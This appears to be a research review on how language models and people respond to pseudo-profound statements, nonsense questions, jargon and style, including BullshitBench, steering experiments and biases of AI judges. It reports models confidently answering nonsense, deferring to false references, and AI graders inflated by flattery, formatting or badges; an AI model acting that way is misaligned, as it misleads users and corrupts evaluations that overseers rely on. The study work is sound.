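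GPT may also have come to recognize some of Heilig's test phrases, a problem Herrera-Berg avoided by using new sentences. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them, but the model might instead have picked them up from online discussion of his work. Either way, a low rating for a published phrase doesn't show that a model can spot new nonsense.

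### What Llama-3 picks up

A rating doesn't show which features of a statement a model responded to. In *Can AI Be Profound?*, Thomas (2026), a psychology student at the University of Newcastle in Australia, looked for those features in Meta's Llama-3. Language models convert the text they read into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. Thomas collected 600 statements, divided equally between literary quotations, pseudo-profound statements and mundane observations such as "Potted plants wilt without regular watering." A classifier, a program trained to predict a statement's category from Llama-3's numbers, was right 98% of the time.

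Llama-3's representations of the statements differed most in how concrete the language was. The quotations and the pseudo-profound statements clustered together because both use abstract words like "love" and "self", while the mundane statements mention things like chairs and plants. Thomas concludes that the model has learned how profound statements sound but not what makes them profound.

Concreteness is the largest difference in Llama-3's representations, but the classifier's accuracy indicates that something else in them separates the real quotations from the pseudo-profound statements. A classifier that identified every mundane statement and guessed between the other two categories would be right only about 67% of the time. Even if all of the actual errors fell in those two categories, the classifier would still have sorted 97% of their statements correctly.

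The classifier may not be detecting meaning. Llama-3 may have seen many of the quotations during training, and pseudo-profound statements tend to reuse a small stock of buzzwords. A classifier could use either clue. It could also pick up information that Llama-3 doesn't use when it answers a question, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how well the model would rate the statements.

Thomas also found that the categories were harder to separate in a version of Llama-3 tuned with human feedback. This fits loosely with Llama-2's higher ratings after RLHF, but the two results measure different things. A model can give higher ratings just by rating everything more generously, whereas a loss of separation would make it harder for a judge to tell the categories apart.

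### BullshitBench

People seldom ask an AI system to rate the depth of a sentence, but they do ask it questions that make no sense. Peter Gostev created BullshitBench to test whether a model points this out or answers anyway. The first version had 55 general questions. According to Arena, the second has 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and uses 13 techniques to combine real terms into nonsense. One question relies on a made-up legal quantity, "fiduciary intensity".

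Three AI judges grade each answer: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An answer is green (2 points) if it clearly rejects the question as incoherent, amber (1 point) if it notes a problem but still goes along with the question, and red (0 points) if it treats the question as valid. The main figure for each model is its share of green answers.

In early 2026, that share ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The developers' results had diverged sharply over time.

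| Developer | Older model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the split to late 2025. Before then, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time. These developers have all released newer models since the table was made in early 2026, so it doesn't show how current systems would do.

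Larger models tended to do better, but size explains only part of the difference in scores. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 78%, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, scored 13%. Arena concludes that developers can train models to notice nonsense and that the ability doesn't come from size alone.

Extra reasoning often didn't help, and in several model families it lowered the score. Arena suggests this may be because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so a model with more time to think may use it to construct an answer. This is plausible, but the benchmark's scoring could also explain the result.

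### What the benchmark's scores leave out

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 of the benchmark's published answers, argues that the scores don't separate noticing nonsense from refusing to engage with it. The judges' instructions give no points to a response that reinterprets the nonsensical terms as a metaphor and then answers the question. A model that notices the problem and tries to be helpful can therefore get the same score as one that notices nothing.

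In its answer about "fiduciary intensity", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the phrase "is not a standard legal term", then defined it and built a scoring framework around it. All three judges gave the answer zero. Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 red answers for phrases like "not a real concept" and found explicit signs that the model had recognized the nonsense in 194, or about 6%. A broader search that included words such as "metaphor" raised the share to 25%, but those words were more common in red answers than in green ones, so they are poor evidence of recognition.

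Moving those 194 answers from red to amber would hardly change the ranking. Anthropic's average would rise from 1.352 to 1.364 points out of 2, and OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782. The search relied on set phrases, so it will have missed models that recognized a problem without mentioning it. Still, answers that openly flag the nonsense and then carry on are too rare to explain Claude's lead.

The zero for Gemini's answer is also defensible. Readers learn that the term isn't standard but then get a method for measuring it, and they may well believe that the method means something. Ashita Orbis accepts this point, particularly for medicine, where a confident protocol for a made-up condition could do harm. But Orbis objects to calling the result a "detection rate" when the judges grade what the model tells the user. Separate scores for noticing the problem and for communicating it would remove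 the confusion.

The critique instead attributes the disappointing effect of reasoning to answer length. In 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning settings, reasoning improved the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. It made Claude's answers 47 characters shorter on average and other models' answers 155 characters longer. Under the instructions, the score depends on whether the answer outweighs the pushback, so an objection that would have earned points in a shorter answer can fail to earn them in a longer one. Changes in length and score were negatively correlated, though only moderately (r = −0.38).

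However, accepting a nonsense question could cause both the long answer and the low score, because a model that accepts the question has more to write than one that rejects it. In the critique's example, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning correctly rejected the question, opening with "There is zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning, it called the same prompt "a magnificent question" and offered to synthesize an answer from several theories. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second answer, but the first would have been better for a user.

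The judges are a further source of error. Arena puts their agreement at about 80%, whereas Ashita Orbis found that at least one judge dissented on 30% of answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.664 with the three grades treated as unordered categories, just below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Gemini gave the middle grade, amber, only 5.2% of the time, so its grading was effectively yes or no.

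GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher on average than the other two judges did. Since each judge supplies a third of the final score, this raised OpenAI's average by about 0.09. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more than six times that, and correcting for the difference would widen it.

A more basic limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense. A model that rejected every unfamiliar question, sensible or not, would get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore can't show whether Claude's 91% reflects sharper judgment, a greater readiness to object, or some of both. Adding difficult but sensible questions from the same five fields, with equally unfamiliar terms, would show how often each model objects when it shouldn't.

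### Recognizing a faulty question and answering it

If a model answers a question without mentioning a problem, we can't tell from the answer whether it detected one. Du and Hu (2026) investigated this in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, using questions that have no valid answer under the rules of mathematics or programming. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model asked for it may answer 0.

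Du and Hu compared impossible questions with matching answerable ones in 11 models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal numbers before it wrote anything and removed the variation that answerable questions have in common, such as topic and format. They then calculated the direction in which the two groups differed:

d = (μ_U − μ_A) / ‖μ_U − μ_A‖

Here μ_U is the average of the remaining numbers for the unanswerable questions, μ_A is the average for the answerable ones, and the double bars mean the length of the difference. To test a new question, the researchers measured how closely its numbers pointed in direction d. Given one unanswerable and one answerable question, this method would pick out the unanswerable one about 94% of the time (a mean AUC of 0.939). Information about whether a question could be answered was therefore present inside the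 models before they began to answer.

Earlier research had found that models refuse harmful requests largely through a single direction of this sort. Du and Hu calculated that direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and compared it with the one for impossible questions. The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. A model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests therefore makes almost no use of the signal that a question is impossible, which would explain why models answer such questions anyway.

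As with Thomas's classifier, finding a signal doesn't prove that it affects what a model writes. To test this, Du and Hu pushed the internal numbers of four of the models along the impossibility direction or against it while the models were writing. This changed whether the models acknowledged that a question was invalid. In the clearest cases in mathematics and code, the push changed the behavior 33 to 52 percentage points more often than a push in a random direction. The models could use the signal once it was strong enough, so their ordinary failure seems to come from a weak connection between recognizing a problem and acting on it.

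LLMs assigned the labels behind these last figures, and Du checked only the uncertain cases by hand. The comparison of directions doesn't depend on those labels, and it gave similar results for models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. This suggests that later training did not create most of the disconnect.

Du and Hu limit their main claims to mathematics and code, so their explanation may not account for BullshitBench's failures. A formal rule makes the cotangent of −540° undefined, and matching questions can isolate that one defect. No such rule covers "fiduciary intensity", so a model has to know enough law to realize that lawyers have no such measure. A model that answers a question about it may have ignored an internal signal or may never have formed one.

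### Why answering nonsense differs from rating it deep

A prompt that asks how profound a statement is tells the model to evaluate it. An ordinary question presupposes that its terms make sense, so the model has to set the task aside to object. GPT-4 gave empty statements high ratings in 2023 even though it could have given them a 1. A model that calculates someone's "fiduciary intensity", however, may be too cooperative to object, even if it would have called the term meaningless when asked.

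Gemini 3.1 Pro was strict with other models that failed to reject BullshitBench's nonsense questions, but it often failed to reject them itself. When it took the test, it clearly rejected only 37% of the questions. As a judge, it gave zero to 58.5% of answers, compared with 48.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42.7% for GPT-5.2, the other two judges. The judges' instructions describe the terminology as nonsensical, so Gemini didn't have to discover the problem itself when judging.

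A model that is good at rejecting nonsense questions may still be a poor judge of depth. A model can spot a fake legal quantity if it knows the law, but no fact contradicts "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". None of these studies gave the same models both tasks, so Claude's 91% is no evidence that it would rate Pennycook's statements or Heilig's passages low.

An AI judge can make both errors at once when it compares two answers to a nonsense question. Suppose one answer explains in two sentences that the question makes no sense, and the other supplies a detailed framework full of technical terms. A judge that accepts the question will rate the first answer as unhelpful and may mistake the second one's jargon for depth. The instructions for BullshitBench's judges included a warning about this. A typical prompt that asks for helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation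 has no such warning, and its criteria of helpfulness and depth favor the framework.

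## Experiments on readability, repetition and jargon in people

When people compare a short, plain answer with a long, technical one, how easy each is to read may influence their choice. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to take in, but that irrelevant brain science or a meaningless equation can raise their opinion of a text. Whether difficult words raise or lower that opinion seems to depend mainly on how much the text explains without them and on whether readers know enough to check them.

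### How ease becomes a judgment of truth

Psychologists call the ease or difficulty of taking in information "processing fluency" (Schwarz, 2023). A text can be easy to take in because the print is clear, the words are common or the reader has met the claim before. Readers often can't tell where the ease came from, so they may attribute it to whatever they are judging, and a statement that reads easily seems true. Readers who notice another cause for the ease or difficulty, such as bad printing, tend to stop relying on it. A lecturer's smooth delivery may influence an audience in a similar way. For AI judges, a counterpart to fluency may be perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

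Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the harder ones true at chance level. The effect was small, with the two conditions differing by 0.13 standard deviations (d = 0.13).

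Repetition has a larger effect. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which participants rated 40 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"). In a second session they rated 40 statements, 20 of them repeated from the first, and judged the repeated ones more likely to be true than the new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Many laboratories have replicated it, and Dechêne and colleagues' meta-analysis of 70 studies found an average effect of d = 0.49.

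People may reason that a claim they remember hearing is probably true, but the effect also appears when they don't recognize the statement. It can also persist when people are warned that a statement is false. Begg and colleagues (1992) presented statements from a man and a woman, and told participants that all of one speaker's statements were true and all of the other's were false. Participants later judged the supposedly false statements true more often than statements they hadn't heard before. They had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements still felt familiar.

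Rhyme may also make a claim easier to process. For *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh collected 30 rhyming sayings that their participants didn't know. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, they replaced the last word of each with a synonym, so that "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". Participants judged the rhyming versions more accurate as descriptions of human behavior.

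Some of the synonyms may have changed more than the sound. "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" contrasts two exact opposites, and replacing "reveals" with "unmasks" weakens the contrast. However, the advantage of the rhyming versions shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, which suggests that the rhyme itself had some influence.

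People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach first showed participants statements that were plainly true or plainly false. For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. This group later believed unfamiliar claims more often when they were hard to read. Training on legibility also made repeated statements seem less true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that the usual link between ease and belief was harder to reverse when people learned the new rule from repeated statements than when they learned it from color contrast. Feedback might therefore correct raters' trust in clean presentation more easily than their trust in familiar claims.

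### When difficult material impresses

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that technical language readers don't understand can raise their ratings of an explanation, which wouldn't happen if ease were all that mattered. They gave people explanations of psychological findings, some good and some circular, and added irrelevant neuroscience to half of them. One of these psychological findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one was only that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The added neuroscience attributed the effect to "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which doesn't explain why it happens.

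Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones, but adding neuroscience made the circular ones more satisfying to novices and students, though not to experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when they contained neuroscience.

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments like this one, with more than 13,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Results varied widely, and the true average may be smaller because there were signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The effect was stronger on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on jury verdicts or how convincing people found the material.

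The wording of an explanation seems to matter more than how scientific it looks. Michael et al. (2013) combined ten of their own experiments with an earlier study and found that adding a brain image had little or no influence on whether people agreed with an article's conclusions. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students. In the first, brain images added nothing to the effect of the neuroscience text.

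It is less clear whether irrelevant neuroscience makes people worse at telling good explanations from bad. It impressed Weisberg's novices and students more in bad explanations than in good ones, but in the first experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues it raised ratings of both. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports two further results from 887 biology and biochemistry students, who each rated one explanation of the finding about knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2 between 2008 and 2022.

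| | Good explanation | Circular explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | 0.83 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| With neuroscience | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The neuroscience removed most of the difference, mainly by making the good explanation less satisfying. But this was a single example, and the results varied a lot from year to year. In an online experiment with 430 people and 18 findings, Väth and colleagues found no reliable evidence that neuroscience changed the gap between good and circular explanations. It did raise ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. In their statistical model, the increase disappeared at a level of expertise between a science degree and a PhD in neuroscience or a related field.

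Irrelevant neuroscience can mislead someone comparing two answers when only one contains it, even if it raises the ratings of good and bad explanations by the same amount.

Mathematics can impress people in the same way. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of people with criminal records. Eriksson chose one of them at random and added a sentence presenting an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

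The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, or about 0.22 standard deviations. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social science, and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract 1.3 points lower with the equation than without it, which could be chance. People who had read more than 100 research papers were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100.

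Eriksson didn't test an added sentence without mathematics, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra length. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer longer explanations. But length can't easily explain why the effect depended on the type of degree. The mathematically trained group also didn't clearly mark the abstract down, even though the equation had nothing to do with either study. Their training may have stopped the equation from impressing them without making them object to it.

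### Obscure authorities

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) suggests why obscurity might help an author. Readers who trust an author assume that a difficult passage is worth interpreting. If they can't work out what it means, they may conclude that the thought is deep rather than that the writing is bad. Sperber argues that the effect can escalate in a group, because readers also trust an author more when other people admire him or her.

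The evidence that people trust reputable sources is better than the evidence that difficulty makes those sources more impressive. In the 24-country study described earlier, people found the same empty statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. Kara-Yakoubian's account of the study suggests that readers rely more on the source when the content is obscure, just as people accept E = mc² without understanding it. But every statement in the study was obscure, so it didn't test whether attributing a clear statement to a scientist would have raised its credibility less.

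*Persuasion and Pragmatics* tested Sperber's idea directly by varying the credibility of the source and the difficulty of the text. A more credible source made people more favorable towards messages on which they had no extreme views, but difficulty had no significant effect. Sperber's account may still hold for devoted readers of a particular thinker, who give the texts far more time and trust than participants in an experiment do.

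### When long words backfire

Daniel Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to using complicated language to make an academic essay sound more valid or intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) tested whether this works.

In the first of five experiments, 71 students judged excerpts from applications to a graduate program in English. Oppenheimer left some excerpts unchanged and replaced words in the others with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67. Replacing every third eligible word lowered the average to −0.17, and replacing every eligible word lowered it to −2.1. In the other experiments, participants rated how intelligent the author seemed, from 1 to 7.

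| What differed | Participants | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two translations of Descartes, with his name | 39 in both Descartes rows | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| The same translations, without his name | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract, simplified or original | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Application essay, clear or awkward font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Application essay, normal or faded print | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

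An obvious objection to the first experiment is that swapping in words from a thesaurus makes any text clumsy. Oppenheimer addressed this by replacing words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones from a thesaurus, and readers judged its author more intelligent.

Only the faded print reversed the pattern. Oppenheimer printed the essay on a printer low on toner, so readers could see why it was hard to read. He argues that they tried not to hold this against the applicant and overcorrected. In the experiment with the awkward font, he printed the instructions in the same font so that participants wouldn't blame the applicant for choosing it, but the difficulty still lowered their ratings.

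The evidence is weaker than Oppenheimer's description of the effect as "extremely robust" suggests. On ordinary two-sided tests, the main results of the first four experiments have p-values between about 0.05 and 0.10, at or just short of the usual cutoff for statistical significance. All four point the same way, so together they are stronger evidence than any one alone. Oppenheimer notes that Stanford students are well educated and may have understood the long words, and that experts might react differently to the jargon of their own field.

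Descartes' name raised the ratings by more than a point and a half, but the harder translation still lowered the author's rating, by 0.9 points with the name and 0.7 without it. This result goes against Sperber's account, although an experiment with 39 participants could have missed a moderate difference.

### What jargon adds to a weak explanation

Oppenheimer put long words into passages that already made sense, whereas the neuroscience Weisberg added had its clearest effect on explanations that explained nothing. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo tested whether this difference accounts for the conflicting results, using nine experiments with 6,698 participants in total.

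One of their topics was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation said only that crushing candy "can result in visible light". The complete one described each step, from the static electricity that crushing produces to the light. A minimal explanation fell between the two. Cruz and Lombrozo either added jargon, such as colliding "charged leptons", or used it to replace plain words. The table shows how many points the jargon added to or took from people's ratings. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be chance.

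| Explanation | Satisfaction: jargon added | Satisfaction: jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility: jargon added | Comprehensibility: jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. In the other two kinds, adding jargon had no clear effect on satisfaction, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered it, much as long words lowered ratings in Oppenheimer's experiments. Complete explanations were still more satisfying than circular ones when both contained jargon, but the gap was smaller. Readers could also find an explanation both harder to understand and more satisfying, so a rating will depend on whether the rater is judging clarity or satisfaction.

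Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, even when the researchers invented the terms, for example by changing "hydrolysis" to "dryholysis", so that readers couldn't have learned any science from them. When participants had to write their own explanations, they became less satisfied with the circular explanations that contained jargon, presumably because they discovered that they still couldn't explain the phenomenon.

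The jargon also made the source seem more expert whether or not the explanation was complete, but it didn't make complete explanations more satisfying. Perceived expertise alone therefore can't explain the result.

This account resolves most but not all of the conflict. Eriksson's abstracts described real studies and weren't circular, yet readers rated them higher with the equation. Perhaps readers thought a short abstract left out the technical part of the work and took the equation as a sign that the work had one. The account also doesn't explain why neuroscience sometimes raises the ratings of good explanations.

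Pseudo-profound statements may seem profound partly because they are easy to read but hard to explain. "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" reads smoothly because its grammar is simple and its words are familiar. Readers struggle only when they try to say what it means, and they may then assume that the abstract words express an idea they have missed.

The smoothness might have a stronger effect because it is unexpected. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams in which people read real words, easy nonwords such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS. They were later most likely to mistake new items for ones they had already seen when the items were easy nonwords, although real words were easier to read. Whittlesea and Williams concluded that people expect real words to be easy, but interpret surprising ease as familiarity. A random sentence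 that reads like a proverb could create a similar impression, but none of these fluency experiments used Pennycook's statements.

### When ease is a sound guide to truth

Reber and Unkelbach argue that trusting what is easy to process makes sense when most of the statements a person has encountered are true. They consider only statements the person has encountered before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy to process. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that such an easily processed statement is true then equals the share of true statements among all those the person has encountered. If that share is above one half, the statement is more likely to be true than false.

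Let t be the share of fluent statements that are true, and j the share of fluent statements that a person judges true. The person's accuracy is then

t × j + (1 − t) × (1 − j)

In one experiment, people judged about 60% of repeated statements true. If 90% of repeated statements are true, accuracy is 58% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), compared with 50% for guessing. If none are true, accuracy falls to 40%.

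Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that most statements people meet are true. For instance, speakers usually try to say what they believe, and a true figure gets repeated more often than any one of the many possible false ones. Reber and Unkelbach expect exceptions in advertising and political campaigns, where people may repeat falsehoods on purpose. Knowing that a source is unreliable may not protect people enough, because they can forget where they heard a claim and still find it familiar.

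The argument justifies a general readiness to believe, but it doesn't show that people can tell true statements from false ones. In the example, the person accepts 60% of both the true and the false statements, so discrimination (d′) is zero. The person does better than guessing only because they have a response bias toward accepting statements and most of the statements are true.

Someone who rates AI answers often needs to tell true claims from false ones. If two equally smooth answers contradict each other, at most one is right, so no more than half of the disputed claims can be true and Reber and Unkelbach's condition fails. Ease can't help the rater choose between them, because they are equally easy to read. If one answer is smoother, ease helps only if smoothness goes with accuracy, and an LLM can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Reber and Unkelbach's analysis also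 doesn't cover claims the rater has never seen before, which are common in an unfamiliar field.

### Predictions for raters outside their own field

Suppose a historian is rating AI answers about molecular biology. Based on Cruz and Lombrozo's results, technical terms should help an answer most when its reasoning has a gap. If two answers both explain every step, the historian will probably prefer the plainer one. Jargon would therefore narrow the difference in ratings between good and bad answers more often than reverse their order. A reversal is most likely when the better answer is plain and a slightly worse one is full of technical terms.

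A biologist should be less susceptible, but Eriksson's results suggest that general research experience wouldn't help the historian much. Even the biologist might ignore irrelevant technical material rather than penalize it. The historian's choice could also depend on the question. If asked which answer is easier to understand, the historian should prefer plain prose, but if asked which explanation is more satisfying, the historian could prefer jargon that hides a gap.

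Repetition could mislead the historian over a longer session. If several models make the same false claim, perhaps because they learned from similar texts, it will become more familiar with each answer and may start to seem true. The experiments on repetition predict this even if the historian no longer remembers seeing the claim. Agreement between the models is evidence for a claim only to the extent that they arrived at it independently.

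## Experiments that change the style but not the content of what AI judges read

Researchers can test whether style sways an AI judge by showing it two answers with the same content and changing one surface feature, such as length or layout. Neither answer is better, so a fair judge should call a tie, or at least not keep favoring the same version. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, scores a judge's bias as

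b = P(prefers the version with the feature) − P(prefers the version without it)

A judge that picks the formatted version in 80% of pairs and the plain one in 10%, and calls the rest ties, has a b of 0.7. A judge with no preference has a b of zero.

It is hard to change an answer's style without changing its quality. Bullet points, for example, can make instructions easier to follow. One safeguard is to ask people whether the quality changed. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) alters a baseline answer in seven ways. Four leave the wording alone and only attach information, such as a prestigious source. In the other three, an LLM rewrites the answer to change its citations, length or tone. In a human evaluation, the rewriting made no measurable difference to how good the answers seemed.

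Other experiments give the attractive style to the wrong answer. One question in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) asks what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the incorrect one cites a 2021 paper to claim that phones die. A judge that picks the incorrect answer has made a mistake, whereas a preference between two equivalent answers may be harmless. But the judge might have picked the incorrect answer even without the citation, so measuring the citation's effect requires testing the judge on the same answer with the citation removed.

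### Length and formatting

Soumik tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025. The formatting test compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The length test compared 50 answers with versions nearly three times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. A positive score in the table means the judge preferred the formatted or longer version.

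| Judge | Formatting | Added length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges clearly preferred formatted answers, but they disagreed about length. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. All five judges could tell when extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

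Two people also judged 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the AI judges and 53% for GPT-4o. Soumik concludes that the four judges were biased and not just responding to better readability. With only 60 human choices, the true human rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and these two people may not be typical. That uncertainty could explain much of the gap between the people and the judge that scored 73%, but not the gap between them and the judge that scored 97%.

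Biases can also fade between generations of models. Earlier studies found that AI judges often favored an answer because it came first or second. When Soumik showed the five judges two identical answers, none had a position bias above 0.04. A developer who relies on an old list of biases might correct for one that newer judges no longer have, while missing one they still have.

### Confidence, repetition and authority

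In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) as judges of pairs of equivalent summaries. Making one summary sound more assertive without changing its facts raised the share of verdicts in its favor by 4 to 11 percentage points. Padding a summary with redundant text had an effect of the same size. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and stronger judges may behave differently.

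AI judges may differ from people more clearly in how they treat hedging. Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and others in which AI judges penalized expressions of uncertainty and people didn't. But a hedge is partly content, because "this is probably true" claims less than "this is certainly true". A judge with information that an answer is correct can reasonably prefer the firmer version, while the hedged version is better if the answer is wrong. An experiment therefore needs both correct and incorrect answers to show that a judge favors confident wording regardless of accuracy.

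Of these experiments, the padding experiment also comes closest to testing repetition. But an AI judge, unlike the people in the repetition experiments, often rates each answer in a fresh session, without access to the earlier ones. Repetition could still influence it through its training data or within a single answer. A direct test would compare an answer that makes a false claim once with one that makes it several times.

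Tapwal's team also attached a credible-looking but uninformative badge to one of two equivalent summaries. For three of the five judges, nearly all of the resulting change in verdicts favored the summary with the badge. This measure gives the direction of the change but not its size, so the effect may have been small.

Larger models don't necessarily resist authority better. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models legal and medical questions along with reference texts, some of which the researchers had altered to mislead, for example by changing the date a law took effect. The prompt allowed the models to discount a text that seemed misleading, but they tended to trust false references over their own knowledge, particularly in law, and larger models were more prone to this. Because the models received false information and not just a prestigious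 name, the study shows trust in documents more than deference to status. The models were also answering questions rather than judging answers, though an AI judge that checks an answer against its sources would face a similar problem.

Rhetorical appeals are hard to classify as style. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses the traditional division into appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. One of its examples of an appeal to credibility is trusting someone's climate predictions because he won a Nobel Prize. Expertise is some evidence that a prediction is right, so a judge that gives it weight isn't necessarily making a mistake. Flattery and pity are clearer cases, because they have no bearing on whether a solution is correct. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested a mixture of such appeals on 14 AI judges of mathematics and found that all of them were susceptible, frequently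 giving inflated scores to wrong solutions.

### Labels that name the author

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) compared how much author labels influence people and models. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They chose 30 of these passages in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 models picked which of the two versions better matched the style. Some judged without labels, some with correct labels, and some with the human and AI labels swapped. The table shows how often people and models chose GPT-4's version.

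| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

People and models both favored whatever the label attributed to a human, but the effect on models was two and a half times as large. All 13 models were more biased than people were on average. The original labels named Queneau, but the models were about as biased when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so respect for a famous writer probably doesn't explain their bias. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by each of them, and the labels still shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

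This comparison is better than most because people and models judged the same passages and answered the same question. But only the models had to explain their choices, which may have led them to pay more attention to the labels.

This bias also differs from most in this area because it works against AI writing. Even without a label, an answer's wording can show that an AI wrote it, for instance if it opens with "As an AI language model".

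### Perplexity as a counterpart to fluency

Perplexity, the nearest thing to fluency in a language model, is low when the model found each token easy to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model predicted for each one. If it gave each of four tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If it gave one of the four a probability of only 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 9.5. A single unexpected word can therefore make a short text look much less predictable.

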